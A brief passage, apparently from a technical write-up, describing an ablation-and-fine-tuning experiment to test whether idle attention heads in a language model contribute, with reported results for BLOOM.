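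For the last row, researchers could remove the idle parts from one copy of the model, leave them free to learn in another, and fine-tune both copies on the same data for the same number of steps. If the copy with the idle parts does better by more than the normal variation between runs, those parts probably contributed. No difference would show only that they did not help on that task with that amount of training. In BLOOM, 15 passes of ordinary training revived no heads, while three passes after a random restart changed the attention of all 108 heads in the first group.
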